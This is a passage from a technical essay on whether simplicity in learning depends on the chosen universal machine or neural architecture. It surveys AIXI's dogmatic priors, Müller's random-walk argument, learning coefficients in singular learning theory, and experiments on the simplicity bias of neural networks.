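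With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99 per cent of the weight, so the agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from any deviation. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third bit right, the agent earns an average reward of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2.

More data does not correct this. While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the original prior assign the same probability to everything the agent observes, so updating leaves their relative weights unchanged. The agent could discover its mistake only by deviating, but under its prior, deviating has lower expected reward than obeying. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

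The construction works only if the agent takes later rewards into account. Future punishment doesn't deter an agent that considers only the next reward, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI then succeeds at predicting sequences. Deliberate exploration also helps. One agent that explores this way approaches optimal performance on average whichever machine defines its prior, but it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

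### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were the natural choice, the constant would no longer matter. Müller tried to derive a natural weighting of machines from the observation that contrived machines are hard to imitate. For example, N needs a million extra bits to imitate B, while B needs one bit to imitate N.

His method is a random walk over universal machines. After reading one bit of input, a universal machine behaves like some other machine, which may itself be universal. The walk moves to that machine and reads another random bit, following only the branches that lead to universal machines. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was. Averaging over machines, weighted by these shares, would give each string a probability that did not depend on any one machine.

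Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. He builds an infinite chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, …, in which Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into Mᵢ₊₁ unless all i bits are zero. The chance of continuing from Mᵢ is 1 − 2^(−i), and the product of these chances over all i is about 0.289. A walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of moving along the chain forever and never returning.

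Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but Müller shows that none of these sets is the unique natural choice. Applying the same computable reshuffling of strings to the output of every machine in such a set produces another set with a stationary distribution, in which each string's probability moves to the string that replaces it.

He interprets the reshuffling as renaming the objects that the strings describe. For example, a physicist could encode the state of a gas by listing the positions of the particles before or after their velocities, and the theory of computation gives no reason to prefer either order. He concludes that all attempts to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, and the wider conclusion depends on the assumption that all computable encodings are equally good.

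A simpler proposal is to allow only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine. This would exclude B, whose interpreter on N is a million bits long. Leike and Hutter object that it only moves the choice to the reference machine. The limit could also fail to exclude the machine behind the dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's figures, that machine needs only about seven bits to imitate the ordinary one when ε = 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple, such as always doing nothing.

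### Does Solomonoff's prior justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that Solomonoff's theory does not justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Solomonoff's predictors favour sequences with short programs and reliably converge to the truth, and some writers conclude from this that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg objects that the predictors' reliability does not come from their preference for simplicity.

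His argument uses a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. A probabilistic source is effective if a program can approximate its probabilities from below. A Bayesian learner can use a prior that gives every effective source a positive weight, with weights that a program can also approximate from below. According to the theorem, such priors produce exactly the same set of predictors as universal machines do. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing a prior, much as choosing an architecture and a prior on its parameters amounts to choosing a prior over functions.

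Any Bayesian learner's total expected excess loss is at most −log₂ W, where W is the prior weight of the true source. If W is 2^(−10), the bound is ten bits, whether the weight reflects a ten-bit program or the analyst's arbitrary choice. Solomonoff's guarantee is this same bound for a prior that gives every effective source some weight, so it assumes the true source is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument shows only that a predictor which assumes an effective source does well when the source is effective.

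Every predictor learns fastest about the sources its prior gives the most weight. The bound is still lower for sources with short programs, so Solomonoff's predictor learns simple patterns faster, but a different machine gives the most weight to different sources. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of machine. The advice to approximate the universal prior therefore does not favour one practical method over another, and anyone designing a learner still has to decide which assumptions suit the data. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw, but later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective and unavoidable way to include prior information.

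## Is there an invariance theorem for learning coefficients?

Hoogland, who compares the choice of architecture to the choice of universal machine, gives a formula for his proposed counterpart of the invariance theorem in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. His "wild conjecture" concerns a true distribution q with coefficient λ₁(q) in one model class and λ₂(q) in another:

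−c < f(λ₁(q)) < f(λ₂(q)) < c

where f is some monotonic function.

### Testing the conjecture

The middle inequality can't hold for every pair of classes, because swapping the two classes reverses it. Hoogland describes the conjecture as similar to equivalence up to a constant, so he probably meant that the difference f(λ₁(q)) − f(λ₂(q)) lies between −c and c.

Skalse replies that a statement like this may hold trivially, since λ has a largest and a smallest value in each class if the parameter space is closed and bounded. With d parameters, a positive prior and a realisable truth, λ lies between 0 and d/2, so its values in two five-parameter classes differ by at most 5/2. In the two polynomial models with opposite rankings, the learning coefficients of 1 and x⁴ differ by 4/9, so a constant of 5/2 allows their order to reverse. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, has no upper limit, so a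 fixed constant becomes negligible for complex enough strings.

Hoogland then suggests requiring f to range over all the real numbers. This doesn't help for a single pair of classes like the polynomial models, where λ takes at most sixteen values because four of the coefficients are powers and each is either zero or not. Since f is finite at each of these values, some c always works.

The conjecture is meaningful only if c stays fixed as the models grow, just as the constant in the invariance theorem stays fixed as strings get longer. In that form it is false. A counterexample uses two models of polynomials with N coefficients, where N is odd and the inputs take at least N distinct values. One model uses a plain parameter for each coefficient, and the other uses the Nth power of a parameter. If the true function is zero, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ in the first model and 1/(2N)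 in the second, so the totals are N/2 and 1/2. The conjecture would then require f(N/2) to stay within c of f(1/2) however large N became, which is impossible for a monotonic function that ranges over all the real numbers.

A weaker version drops the constant and requires only that the two classes rank functions in the same order, so that λ₂(q) = g(λ₁(q)) for some increasing function g. The reversed ranking rules this out too. No function g, increasing or not, works for those two models, because the zero function and x⁴ both have λ ≈ 0.894 in the first model, while in the second the zero function has 0.894 and x⁴ has 1.338.

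Linear networks satisfy the weaker version in one direction. With three inputs and three outputs, widening the network from two hidden units to three keeps the coefficients for ranks 0, 1 and 2 in the same order. At width 5 all three are equal, so no function recovers the width-2 values from the width-5 values.

### Symmetries and universality

Hoogland replies to Skalse with an analogy from physics. Near a critical point, many materials with different microscopic details behave alike on a large scale. Physicists call this universality, and a system's symmetries determine which universality class it belongs to. Hoogland suggests that the same may be true of neural networks. The parameter-function map fixes a network's symmetries, and if those determine how the network behaves, most of the map's other details are irrelevant. Skalse answers that this depends on what "most" means, since fully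 connected and convolutional networks generalise in noticeably different ways.

The two polynomial models are a counterexample to the simplest version of this idea, because neither has any symmetries and yet they rank the same functions in opposite orders. A universality theorem would also have to exclude maps that are flat at selected functions, as high powers are at zero.

It would also have to account for where in parameter space each symmetry occurs. Murfet tells Filan that scaling symmetries like those of ReLU networks would be "a boring technical thing" if they were the only kind. Like Hoogland, he is more interested in symmetries that differ between regions, which he thinks reflect different ways of modelling the truth.

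Hoogland also suggests, more ambitiously, that the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the parameters) may contain all the relevant information. Skalse first answered that with infinite data the landscape determines the parameter-function map on the data distribution, but later corrected himself. If the true function is zero, for example, the models wx and −wx have the same loss at every w but compute different functions, so the landscape does not determine the map.

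### When one architecture dominates another

A weaker result does hold for every pair of architectures, and it comes from comparing their priors over functions, which determine V(ε). Suppose there is a positive constant c such that, for all small ε,

V_B(ε) ≥ c · V_A(ε)

We can then say that architecture B dominates architecture A near the truth. One way to guarantee this is for B's prior to give every set of functions at least c times the probability that A's prior gives it. The consequence for λ takes three steps:

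1. By the volume law, V_A shrinks like ε^(λ_A) and V_B like ε^(λ_B), apart from logarithms.
2. If λ_B were larger than λ_A, the ratio V_B/V_A would go to zero, and no positive c would satisfy the inequality.
3. Therefore λ_B ≤ λ_A. If the two are equal, the same argument applied to the logarithms gives m_B ≥ m_A.

If each architecture dominates the other, λ and m are the same in both. Any two universal machines dominate each other in this sense, because each can run an interpreter for the other. Between architectures that dominate each other, λ is even more stable than Kolmogorov complexity, because a constant factor in the prior adds a constant to a code length but does not change an exponent such as λ.

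If B dominates A with constant c on every set of functions, B's marginal likelihood for any finite dataset is at least c times A's. B's free energy therefore exceeds A's by at most log(1/c), regardless of the number of examples or their source. The bound for Solomonoff's prior has the same form.

We can always build an architecture that dominates two others, A and B, by adding a switch. An unobserved fair coin flip selects A or B before learning starts. The combined prior gives every set of functions at least half the probability that either A or B gives it. The combined architecture's λ is therefore the smaller of the two coefficients, and its free energy is at most log 2, or one bit, above the lower of the two free energies.

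### Volume zero

A continuous dial in place of the coin makes the cost grow with the data. Let A be the model ax and B the model bx², with a and b uniform between −1 and 1, and let the true function be x/2. A alone has λ = 1/2. Now combine the two as

f(x) = s · ax + (1 − s) · bx²

with s uniform between 0 and 1. A solution needs sa = 1/2 and (1 − s)b = 0. The first condition contributes 1/2 to λ. The second is a product of two parameters and contributes another 1/2 with m = 2, so the total is λ = 1 and m = 2. The learner pays an extra ½ log n − log log n for having the dial. The coin selects A with probability 1/2, but the dial is at exactly s = 1 with probability zero.

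Ordinary architectures are usually related in the same way as A and the model with the dial. The larger one can compute every function the smaller one can, but the parameter settings that do so have volume zero. For example, a linear network with two hidden units can represent any map of rank 1, but randomly drawn weights have probability zero of giving a map of rank exactly 1. In a network with one hidden unit, that probability is one. When the true map has rank 1 and there are three inputs and three outputs, adding the second hidden unit raises λ from 5/2 to 7/2 and m from 1 to 2.

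| Examples | Coin | Dial | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 10⁶ | 0.7 | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| 10⁹ | 0.7 | 7.3 | 17.7 |

The table gives the extra free energy in natural-log units, omitting constants for the dial and the hidden unit. A change of universal machine behaves like the coin, but its constant is usually much larger. A change of architecture can behave like the dial or the hidden unit, in which case no constant bounds the extra free energy for all n.

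Some ordinary architectures don't have this problem. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs between −1 and 1, in which each hidden unit contributes a · ReLU(wx + b) and all parameters are uniform between −1 and 1. If we add a hidden unit, it outputs zero on every input when b ≤ −|w|, which is true for a quarter of all pairs (w, b). The wider network's prior therefore gives every set of functions at least a quarter of the probability that the narrower network's prior gives it. So adding a unit cannot raise λ, and it raises the free energy by at most log 4, or two bits, for any amount of data.

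The argument works only if the activation function can switch a unit off over a whole range of weights. A spare unit a · tanh(wx + b) is zero on all inputs only if a = 0 or w and b are both zero, and these settings have volume zero. The argument also works in only one direction, because a narrower network cannot dominate a wider one near a function with more bends than the narrower network can represent. So there is no invariance theorem even for ReLU networks, but the penalty for widening one is a constant for each unit instead of a multiple of log n.

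### Replacing a machine with a network

Bushnaq asks in *From SLT to AIT* whether a learner could switch between a universal machine and a neural network with as little overhead as between two universal machines. He starts from a computable version of Solomonoff's learner, which gives equal prior probability to all programs of exactly T bits and limits each to s cells of memory and t steps.

Short programs still have an advantage. *From SLT to AIT* explains that if a program needs only C bits, the remaining T − C bits can take any values without affecting what it computes, so at least a fraction 2^(−C) of all T-bit strings implement it. The learner's total prediction error, in bits, is therefore at most that of any program in the set plus the length of that program's shortest version.

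Bushnaq's third claim is that this learner is "still somewhat invariant" to the choice of universal machine. Moving from machine M₂ to M₃ adds at most C(M₂, M₃) bits to the bound, where C(M₂, M₃) is the length of the interpreter for M₂ on M₃. He expects this length to be small for most machines people would consider using.

The new machine, M₃, also needs more time and memory than M₂ because it has to simulate it. Its memory limit has to grow by a constant factor, and its time limit from t to a constant multiple of t log₂ t. For a program that runs for a million steps, log₂ t is about 20, so M₃ may need twenty million steps times that constant. If M₃ has the same limits as M₂, a program that barely finishes on M₂ may not finish on M₃, and the bound no longer covers it.

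His two conjectures replace one of the machines with a neural network. In the first, the learner uses programs but competes with a network at parameter setting w*. Over n labels, its total error should exceed the network's by at most

C(w*, ε) + C(network on machine) + n(ε + ε̃)

The first term is log₂(1/V), where V is the volume in Bushnaq's bound for the worst case over all inputs. The second is the length of a program that describes the architecture to precision ε̃. In the second conjecture the learner uses a network and competes with a program μ*. Its total error should exceed the program's by at most

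C(μ*) + C(machine on network, ε) + nε

where C(μ*) is the length of the program and the middle term is the cost of making the network simulate the machine to precision ε. If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with a neural network would be almost like changing programming languages. Bushnaq writes "almost" because the terms containing ε do not appear when one machine replaces another.

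He guesses that something like the first conjecture is true, because a universal machine with enough time can simulate any network to any precision. He thinks the second is false in general, since many architectures cannot simulate a universal machine. His definition of a neural network includes a family of polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like a uniform prior over programs.

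The second conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a machine with limited time and memory. Recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, can do this, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be enough, but his attempt at a proof for transformers ran into a problem with unused units. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, he describes storing each bit of a program in one ReLU unit, so a short program leaves many units unused. A very negative bias keeps an unused unit off and lets its other weights take almost any values, but the proof would require the bias to be completely free as well.

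The two bits that each spare unit adds in the one-layer network are a simple case of this. A thousand idle units could add as many as 2,000 bits, while the unused bits of a program add none. In Bushnaq's construction, the incomplete freedom leaves a factor greater than one in front of C(μ*). If that factor were 1.5, a 1,000-bit program could take 1,500 bits on the network, and a million-bit program could take 1.5 million. The difference would grow with the program's length, so no constant could bound it, and the network could rank a 1,200-bit program ahead of a 1,000-bit one however many other such pairs there were. Bushnaq had not tried the proof for recurrent networks and left open whether a better construction would succeed or the architecture needs some further property.

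Even if the second conjecture is true, the overhead it gives may not be constant. Suppose that simulating the machine requires 1,000 weights, each uniform over a range of length one, to lie in intervals of length ε. This takes 1,000 · log₂(1/ε) bits, and the bound adds nε. Choosing ε to minimize the total gives about 10,900 bits for a million labels and 20,800 for a billion, so the total grows logarithmically with n. Units that stay off over a range of weights could reduce this growth, but Bushnaq does not say how the number of bits needed for the simulation depends on ε.

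The conjectures also concern only Bayesian learners. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry debate an informal version of the idea, in which a good architecture behaves roughly like a universal machine with limited computing power and its parameter settings serve as programs. Dmitry objects that gradient descent does not sample from the Bayesian prior. His example is parity, deciding whether an odd number of the relevant input bits are ones. An efficient solution exists, but he says that gradient descent provably cannot find it directly, and that a network that learns the task must reach a less efficient solution by a longer route. Lucius agrees that the slides he presented were simplified.

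### From λ to program length

The direction that Bushnaq expects to hold, from networks to programs, also has a counterpart for λ. It uses the code of Urdshals and colleagues, whose overhead is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant when sender and receiver share an architecture. Their theorem assumes independent examples from a realisable truth, finitely many possible outcomes, and a fixed minimum probability for every outcome throughout the model. Each point in the shared grid has a name of length log(1/V), where V is the share of parameter space whose distributions are within divergence ε of it. The rest of the proof has two steps:

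1. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, names a nearby grid point and encodes the data with it. If ε is proportional to 1/n, using the grid point in place of the true distribution lengthens the encoded data by only a constant. A finer grid would lengthen the names without saving much on the data, because the best-fitting distribution is itself about 1/n away from the truth.
2. The volume around the chosen grid point lies between two volumes around the true distribution, at tolerances that differ from ε by constant factors. The volume law then gives the length of the name.

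Urdshals and colleagues contrast their code with one that treats all distributions alike, as Jeffreys' prior does for a regular model. They designed their code to be shorter for distributions that the architecture makes simple.

A universal machine can act as the receiver if we include a description of the architecture in the program. Let ℓ(A) be the length of a program that describes architecture A and constructs the grid. If the machine is also told n, then with high probability

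K(data) ≤ log₂(1/q(data)) + λ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ log n + ℓ(A) + a constant

Each architecture that can represent the truth gives its own upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which does not depend on the architecture. If λ is 5/2 in one architecture and 7/2 in another, with m = 1 in both, the λ terms in their bounds differ by about 20 bits for a million examples.

Because of the term ℓ(A), the lookup table with λ = 1/16 is not a counterexample. The architecture that gives the table this low coefficient has the whole table built in, so ℓ(A) is at least roughly the length of the table's shortest description. A low λ implies a short program only if the architecture also has a short description.

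A high λ does not imply a long program. For example, a coin might land heads with probability 1/3, and a model might have one parameter for that probability, restricted to values between 0.1 and 0.9. The model is regular with λ = 1/2, so its code uses about 10 bits to specify the probability for a million tosses and about 15 for a billion. A program can instead contain the fraction 1/3, which takes the same number of bits however many tosses there are. If the probability had no short description, the program would also need more bits as the number of tosses grew, because more tosses justify specifying more digits.

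Urdshals and colleagues also tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 for the models they show, although they left some checkpoints out of the fits. This is good evidence that the estimates track how compressible a network is as it trains, but each fit follows a single model, so the results are not evidence that coefficients from different architectures are comparable.

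A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* derives a similar one-way bound for the prior over functions. Suppose there are finitely many functions and the parameter-function map M has a description of ℓ(M) bits. Anyone who knows the map can identify a function with prior probability P(f) in about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + ℓ(M) + a constant)

If the map takes 10,000 bits to describe, a function of complexity 50,000 bits has a prior probability of at most about 2^(−40,000), apart from the constant. Every architecture with a short description therefore gives very complex functions a low probability.

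The inequality sets no lower bound on the probability of simple functions. The commenter points out that polynomial fitting also uses a simple map but generalises poorly, and that a feed-forward network cannot easily express some functions that a short program computes with a loop. On this account, all simple architectures give low probability to highly complex functions, but this doesn't explain why neural networks give low probability to fewer of the useful simple ones than other architectures do.

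## Do real neural networks agree about which functions are simple?

The two polynomial models that rank the same functions in opposite orders rely on ninth powers, which working networks don't use. If the architectures people use all ranked functions alike, it would matter much less in practice that simplicity depends on the architecture. Most experiments on this question study the prior over functions rather than λ. Researchers draw a network's parameters at random and record which functions appear. Skalse recommends this kind of direct study of the parameter-function map.

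### Counting functions under random parameters

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. They sampled up to ten billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

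The frequencies across the ten billion draws followed Zipf's law, and the function of rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function therefore had a probability of about 1 per cent. If every function were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly all differ. The law implies that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁰.

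They estimated each function's complexity by running a Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm on its 128 bits. The algorithm builds a dictionary of the patterns it finds, and a longer dictionary means a more complex function. Every frequent function had a low complexity. Frequency also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function, although the two measures detect different regularities. Drawing the parameters from Gaussian or uniform distributions of several widths made little difference. For a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, frequency had a similar correlation with another measure of complexity.

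### An upper bound without a lower bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a result from *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The result adapts the coding theorem, which concerns a universal machine fed with random bits. By that theorem, the probability that the machine outputs x is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The lower bound holds because the random bits have probability 2^(−K(x)) of spelling out the shortest program for x.

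For an ordinary map, such as the one from parameters to functions, only the upper bound still holds. A commenter on Skalse's post derived this same bound, P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant), where the constant depends on the length of the map's description.

Since K(x) is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replace it with a compression estimate K̃(x) and use the bound 2^(−aK̃(x) + b), where a and b depend on the map but not on x. They require the map to be nonlinear, have a short description and have many more inputs than outputs. The map also must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which have a short program that a compressor cannot find.

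The bound makes complex functions rare without guaranteeing that simple ones are common. For example, an architecture could have 128 weights, one for each possible input, and output 1 when the weight for that input is positive. With a prior symmetric about zero, every function then has probability 2^(−128). This satisfies the bound, because a program not much longer than 128 bits can list any function's 128 outputs. The argument describes the form that any bias will take, but Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that it does not prove that maps are biased.

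A simple function can also be common in one architecture and impossible in another. The table gives an example with two architectures, each a single unit with seven binary inputs and seven weights. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and its weights have a symmetric prior. A cosine unit outputs 1 if the cosine of the weighted sum is negative, and its weights are uniform between 0 and 2π. The table compares the function that always outputs 0 with PARITY, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1.

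| Architecture | Probability of constant 0 | Probability of PARITY |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | 1 in 128 | 0 |
| Cosine unit | about 1 in 24,000 | about 1 in 24,000 |

The threshold unit outputs 0 everywhere if all seven weights are negative. It cannot compute PARITY, because outputting 1 whenever a single bit is 1 requires every weight to be positive, and the unit would then also output 1 when two bits are 1, where PARITY is 0. In the cosine unit, adding π to every weight flips the sign of the cosine on exactly the inputs with an odd number of ones. This turns the constant function into PARITY without changing the prior, so the two functions are equally likely. Both architectures have short descriptions, and the coding-theorem bound holds for both.

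Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, describe such outputs as simple patterns that a particular map is not good at generating. For example, in the map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into, two shapes have the same estimated complexity, but one is about 560 times as likely as the other, which contains isolated bonds that RNA rarely forms. They also show that the total probability of all outputs that fall Δ bits or more below the upper bound is at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10 this is 0.2 per cent, so most random draws land fairly close to the bound. The probability of any single simple function can still be far below it.

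### How strong the bias has to be

The 2018 experiment left open whether the bias towards simple functions makes networks generalise, because it had no way to vary the bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varies it by replacing ReLU units with tanh units and changing the spread of the initial weights. The network has ten layers of width 40 and the same seven binary inputs, and its weights are drawn from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations σ between 1 and 8. At σ = 1 the prior over functions is nearly the same as for a ReLU network. As σ grows, the tanh network enters a chaotic regime and the bias weakens, whereas changing σ barely affects a ReLU network.

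Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones. At σ = 1, a function's probability falls with complexity about as fast as 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in the number of functions, so a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity. At σ = 8, the probability falls more slowly, so most draws are complex.

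A small change in how quickly probability falls with complexity K can change which functions a learner finds. Suppose that a function's probability falls like 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K). A function that is 100 bits more complex is still less likely by a factor of 2^90, but there are 2^100 times as many functions at that level, so as a group they are about a thousand times as likely. Both priors rank every pair of functions in the same order, yet a learner would usually find much more complex functions with the 2^(−0.9K) prior. Two architectures can therefore agree about which functions are simpler and still learn different things.

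Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks with a variant of stochastic gradient descent on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The σ = 1 network generalised much better than the σ = 8 network when the target function was simple, and both did badly on very complex targets. In one test with 100 training inputs, across ten thousand samples, all the σ = 1 solutions had a Lempel-Ziv complexity below about 70 and all the σ = 8 solutions were above that.

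Multiplying the prior over complexity by a term that measures fit to the data predicted the complexity of the trained networks' solutions fairly well. This is evidence that the prior over functions matters for gradient descent as well as for a Bayesian learner, at least in small networks. On the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, larger σ and greater depth also led to more complex random functions and worse generalisation.

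Mingard and colleagues call σ = 8 artificial. They separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why some generalise better than others, and they answer the first by saying that ordinary networks share a bias close to 2^(−K). However, they compare the tanh and ReLU networks using curves of probability against rank and against complexity, and two networks can have identical curves but order equally complex functions differently.

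### Changing the components

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared a wider range of architectures and concluded that neural networks have no inherent preference for simplicity. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. Their main measure of complexity was the average frequency of the waves that make up the image, so a smooth gradient is simple and fine-grained noise is complex. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave closely correlated results.

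| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Other activations, such as tanh and sine |
| Residual connections | Size of the bias terms | Multiplying internal signals together |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Small weights | | Large weights |

Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose parameters are the strengths and phases of a set of waves. With random parameters, its functions look like white noise, and they found it practically useless after training.

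The same components matter in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. An untrained GPT-2, given fresh random weights for each sequence, generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens that were fairly compressible. The sequences were more compressible when ReLU replaced the usual activation, and less compressible when tanh or sine did.

These are averages over random draws, and an average can change while the order of individual functions stays the same, as the comparison of 2^(−K) with 2^(−0.9K) shows. Trained networks give more direct evidence of disagreement. In one task, the label depends on the sum of several whole numbers modulo M, and a smaller M makes the correct function oscillate faster. A ReLU network generalised only for the largest of three values of M, although it could fit the training data for the others. Some networks with other activations solved all three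 versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the signals entering each unit.

In a second set of experiments, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, adapted the activation function to each task. They represented it as a chain of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with the activation fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to improve accuracy on held-out data.

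Learning the activation function brought almost no benefit for image classification. When the search began from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The gains were large in other domains. On 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks, a single activation learned from all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for ReLU. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activations removed most of the gap between neural networks and decision trees. The best complexity varied between these datasets.

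Their experiment on shortcut learning compares what different architectures learn from the same data. Each training picture joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half is enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, so its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with an activation optimised for the photographs used them much more, but with enough training, such networks came to rely mainly on the simpler digits.

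The researchers chose that activation because it favoured photographs, so the result shows what changing the architecture can do, not how often ordinary architectures disagree. Standard designs appear to agree broadly. Networks with ReLU, GELU and similar activations all favour smooth functions, and so do transformers built from the same parts. Teney and colleagues argue that they agree because researchers selected these components by trial and error, largely on vision tasks. If so, architectures developed for other kinds of data might not favour the same functions.

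### What transformers find hard

PARITY has a very short program, but transformers have difficulty learning it on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped. For PARITY on n bits, sensitivity is always n. For MAJORITY, which reports whether most of the bits are ones, average sensitivity over all inputs grows only like √n, because a single flip changes the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal.

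Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights stop it from computing the function correctly. In their training runs, the loss around PARITY solutions became steeper as inputs got longer, while the loss around MAJORITY solutions hardly changed. Both functions have short programs, so program length does not predict which one a transformer learns more easily.

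Depth also affects which functions a transformer can compute. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can only compute functions whose average sensitivity is at most √n, up to logarithmic factors, which rules out PARITY. It also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Chiang and Cholak in which layer normalisation strongly affected how well transformers learned sensitive functions.

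A function that is hard for a transformer answering at once can be easy for the same transformer when it writes out intermediate steps. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), minima for PARITY are much less steep when the model writes out these steps. It can then keep a running parity, so each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit.

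*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that the theory applies only to Boolean functions with uniformly distributed inputs, which excludes ordinary text. Within that scope, the results suggest that transformers share a bias toward functions that depend on few input bits. Teney and colleagues' ReLU networks have a similar bias toward outputs that change slowly.

### Frequency is not the learning coefficient

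None of these experiments measures λ. A function's frequency under random parameters is the volume of parameter settings that compute it exactly, while λ is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of nearly correct settings shrinks as the tolerance falls. If the loss is the fraction of wrong outputs, then for functions with 128 output bits, only exactly correct settings qualify once the tolerance is below 1/128. The volume then stays at P(f) as the tolerance falls further, so λ is zero for every function with a positive frequency. All 39 orders of magnitude of variation in P(f) are in the constant factor, which λ doesn't include.

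With a smooth loss the exponents are no longer zero, but two priors can still give the same λ but different frequencies. Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks, for example, have Gaussian priors that are positive everywhere, so on any bounded region of parameter space, σ = 1 and σ = 8 give the same λ for every true distribution that the network can represent there. Yet at this scale the two priors gave very different frequencies, and the trained networks reached different solutions despite the equal learning coefficients.

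Teney and colleagues found that adding units to a layer did not change the typical complexity of random functions. But in a linear network with three inputs and three outputs, increasing the width from 2 to 4 raises the λ of a rank-1 map from 7/2 to 9/2. These are different kinds of network, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to infer agreement about λ from agreement in random sampling.

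The steep minima of transformers also do not show that PARITY has a higher λ than MAJORITY. Making a minimum steeper reduces the volume of good settings, and so the frequency, without changing the exponent λ.

A direct test would estimate λ for the same set of functions in several architectures and compare the rankings. A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, though a more thorough one might. The closest result it found is in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025), which treats a trained network as a physical system of interacting magnetic spins and, instead of λ, measures how closely independent copies of that system resemble each other. Its experiments trained networks of various depths, each with 768 hidden units in total, on the same tasks. The resemblance curves differed between architectures, and the architecture with the greatest resemblance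 changed with the task. Networks trained on the same task can therefore differ measurably in internal structure, but these experiments don't show whether their learning coefficients rank functions in the same order.

Theory could supply part of the comparison. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound that holds for any analytic activation function, including tanh and sine but not ReLU. For networks with a single input unit, the bound equals the exact coefficient in the cases already known. Where it is only an upper bound, it cannot show which of two activations gives a function the lower λ, because the network with the lower bound may have the higher coefficient.

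## Does Goodman's grue problem apply to what a network learns?

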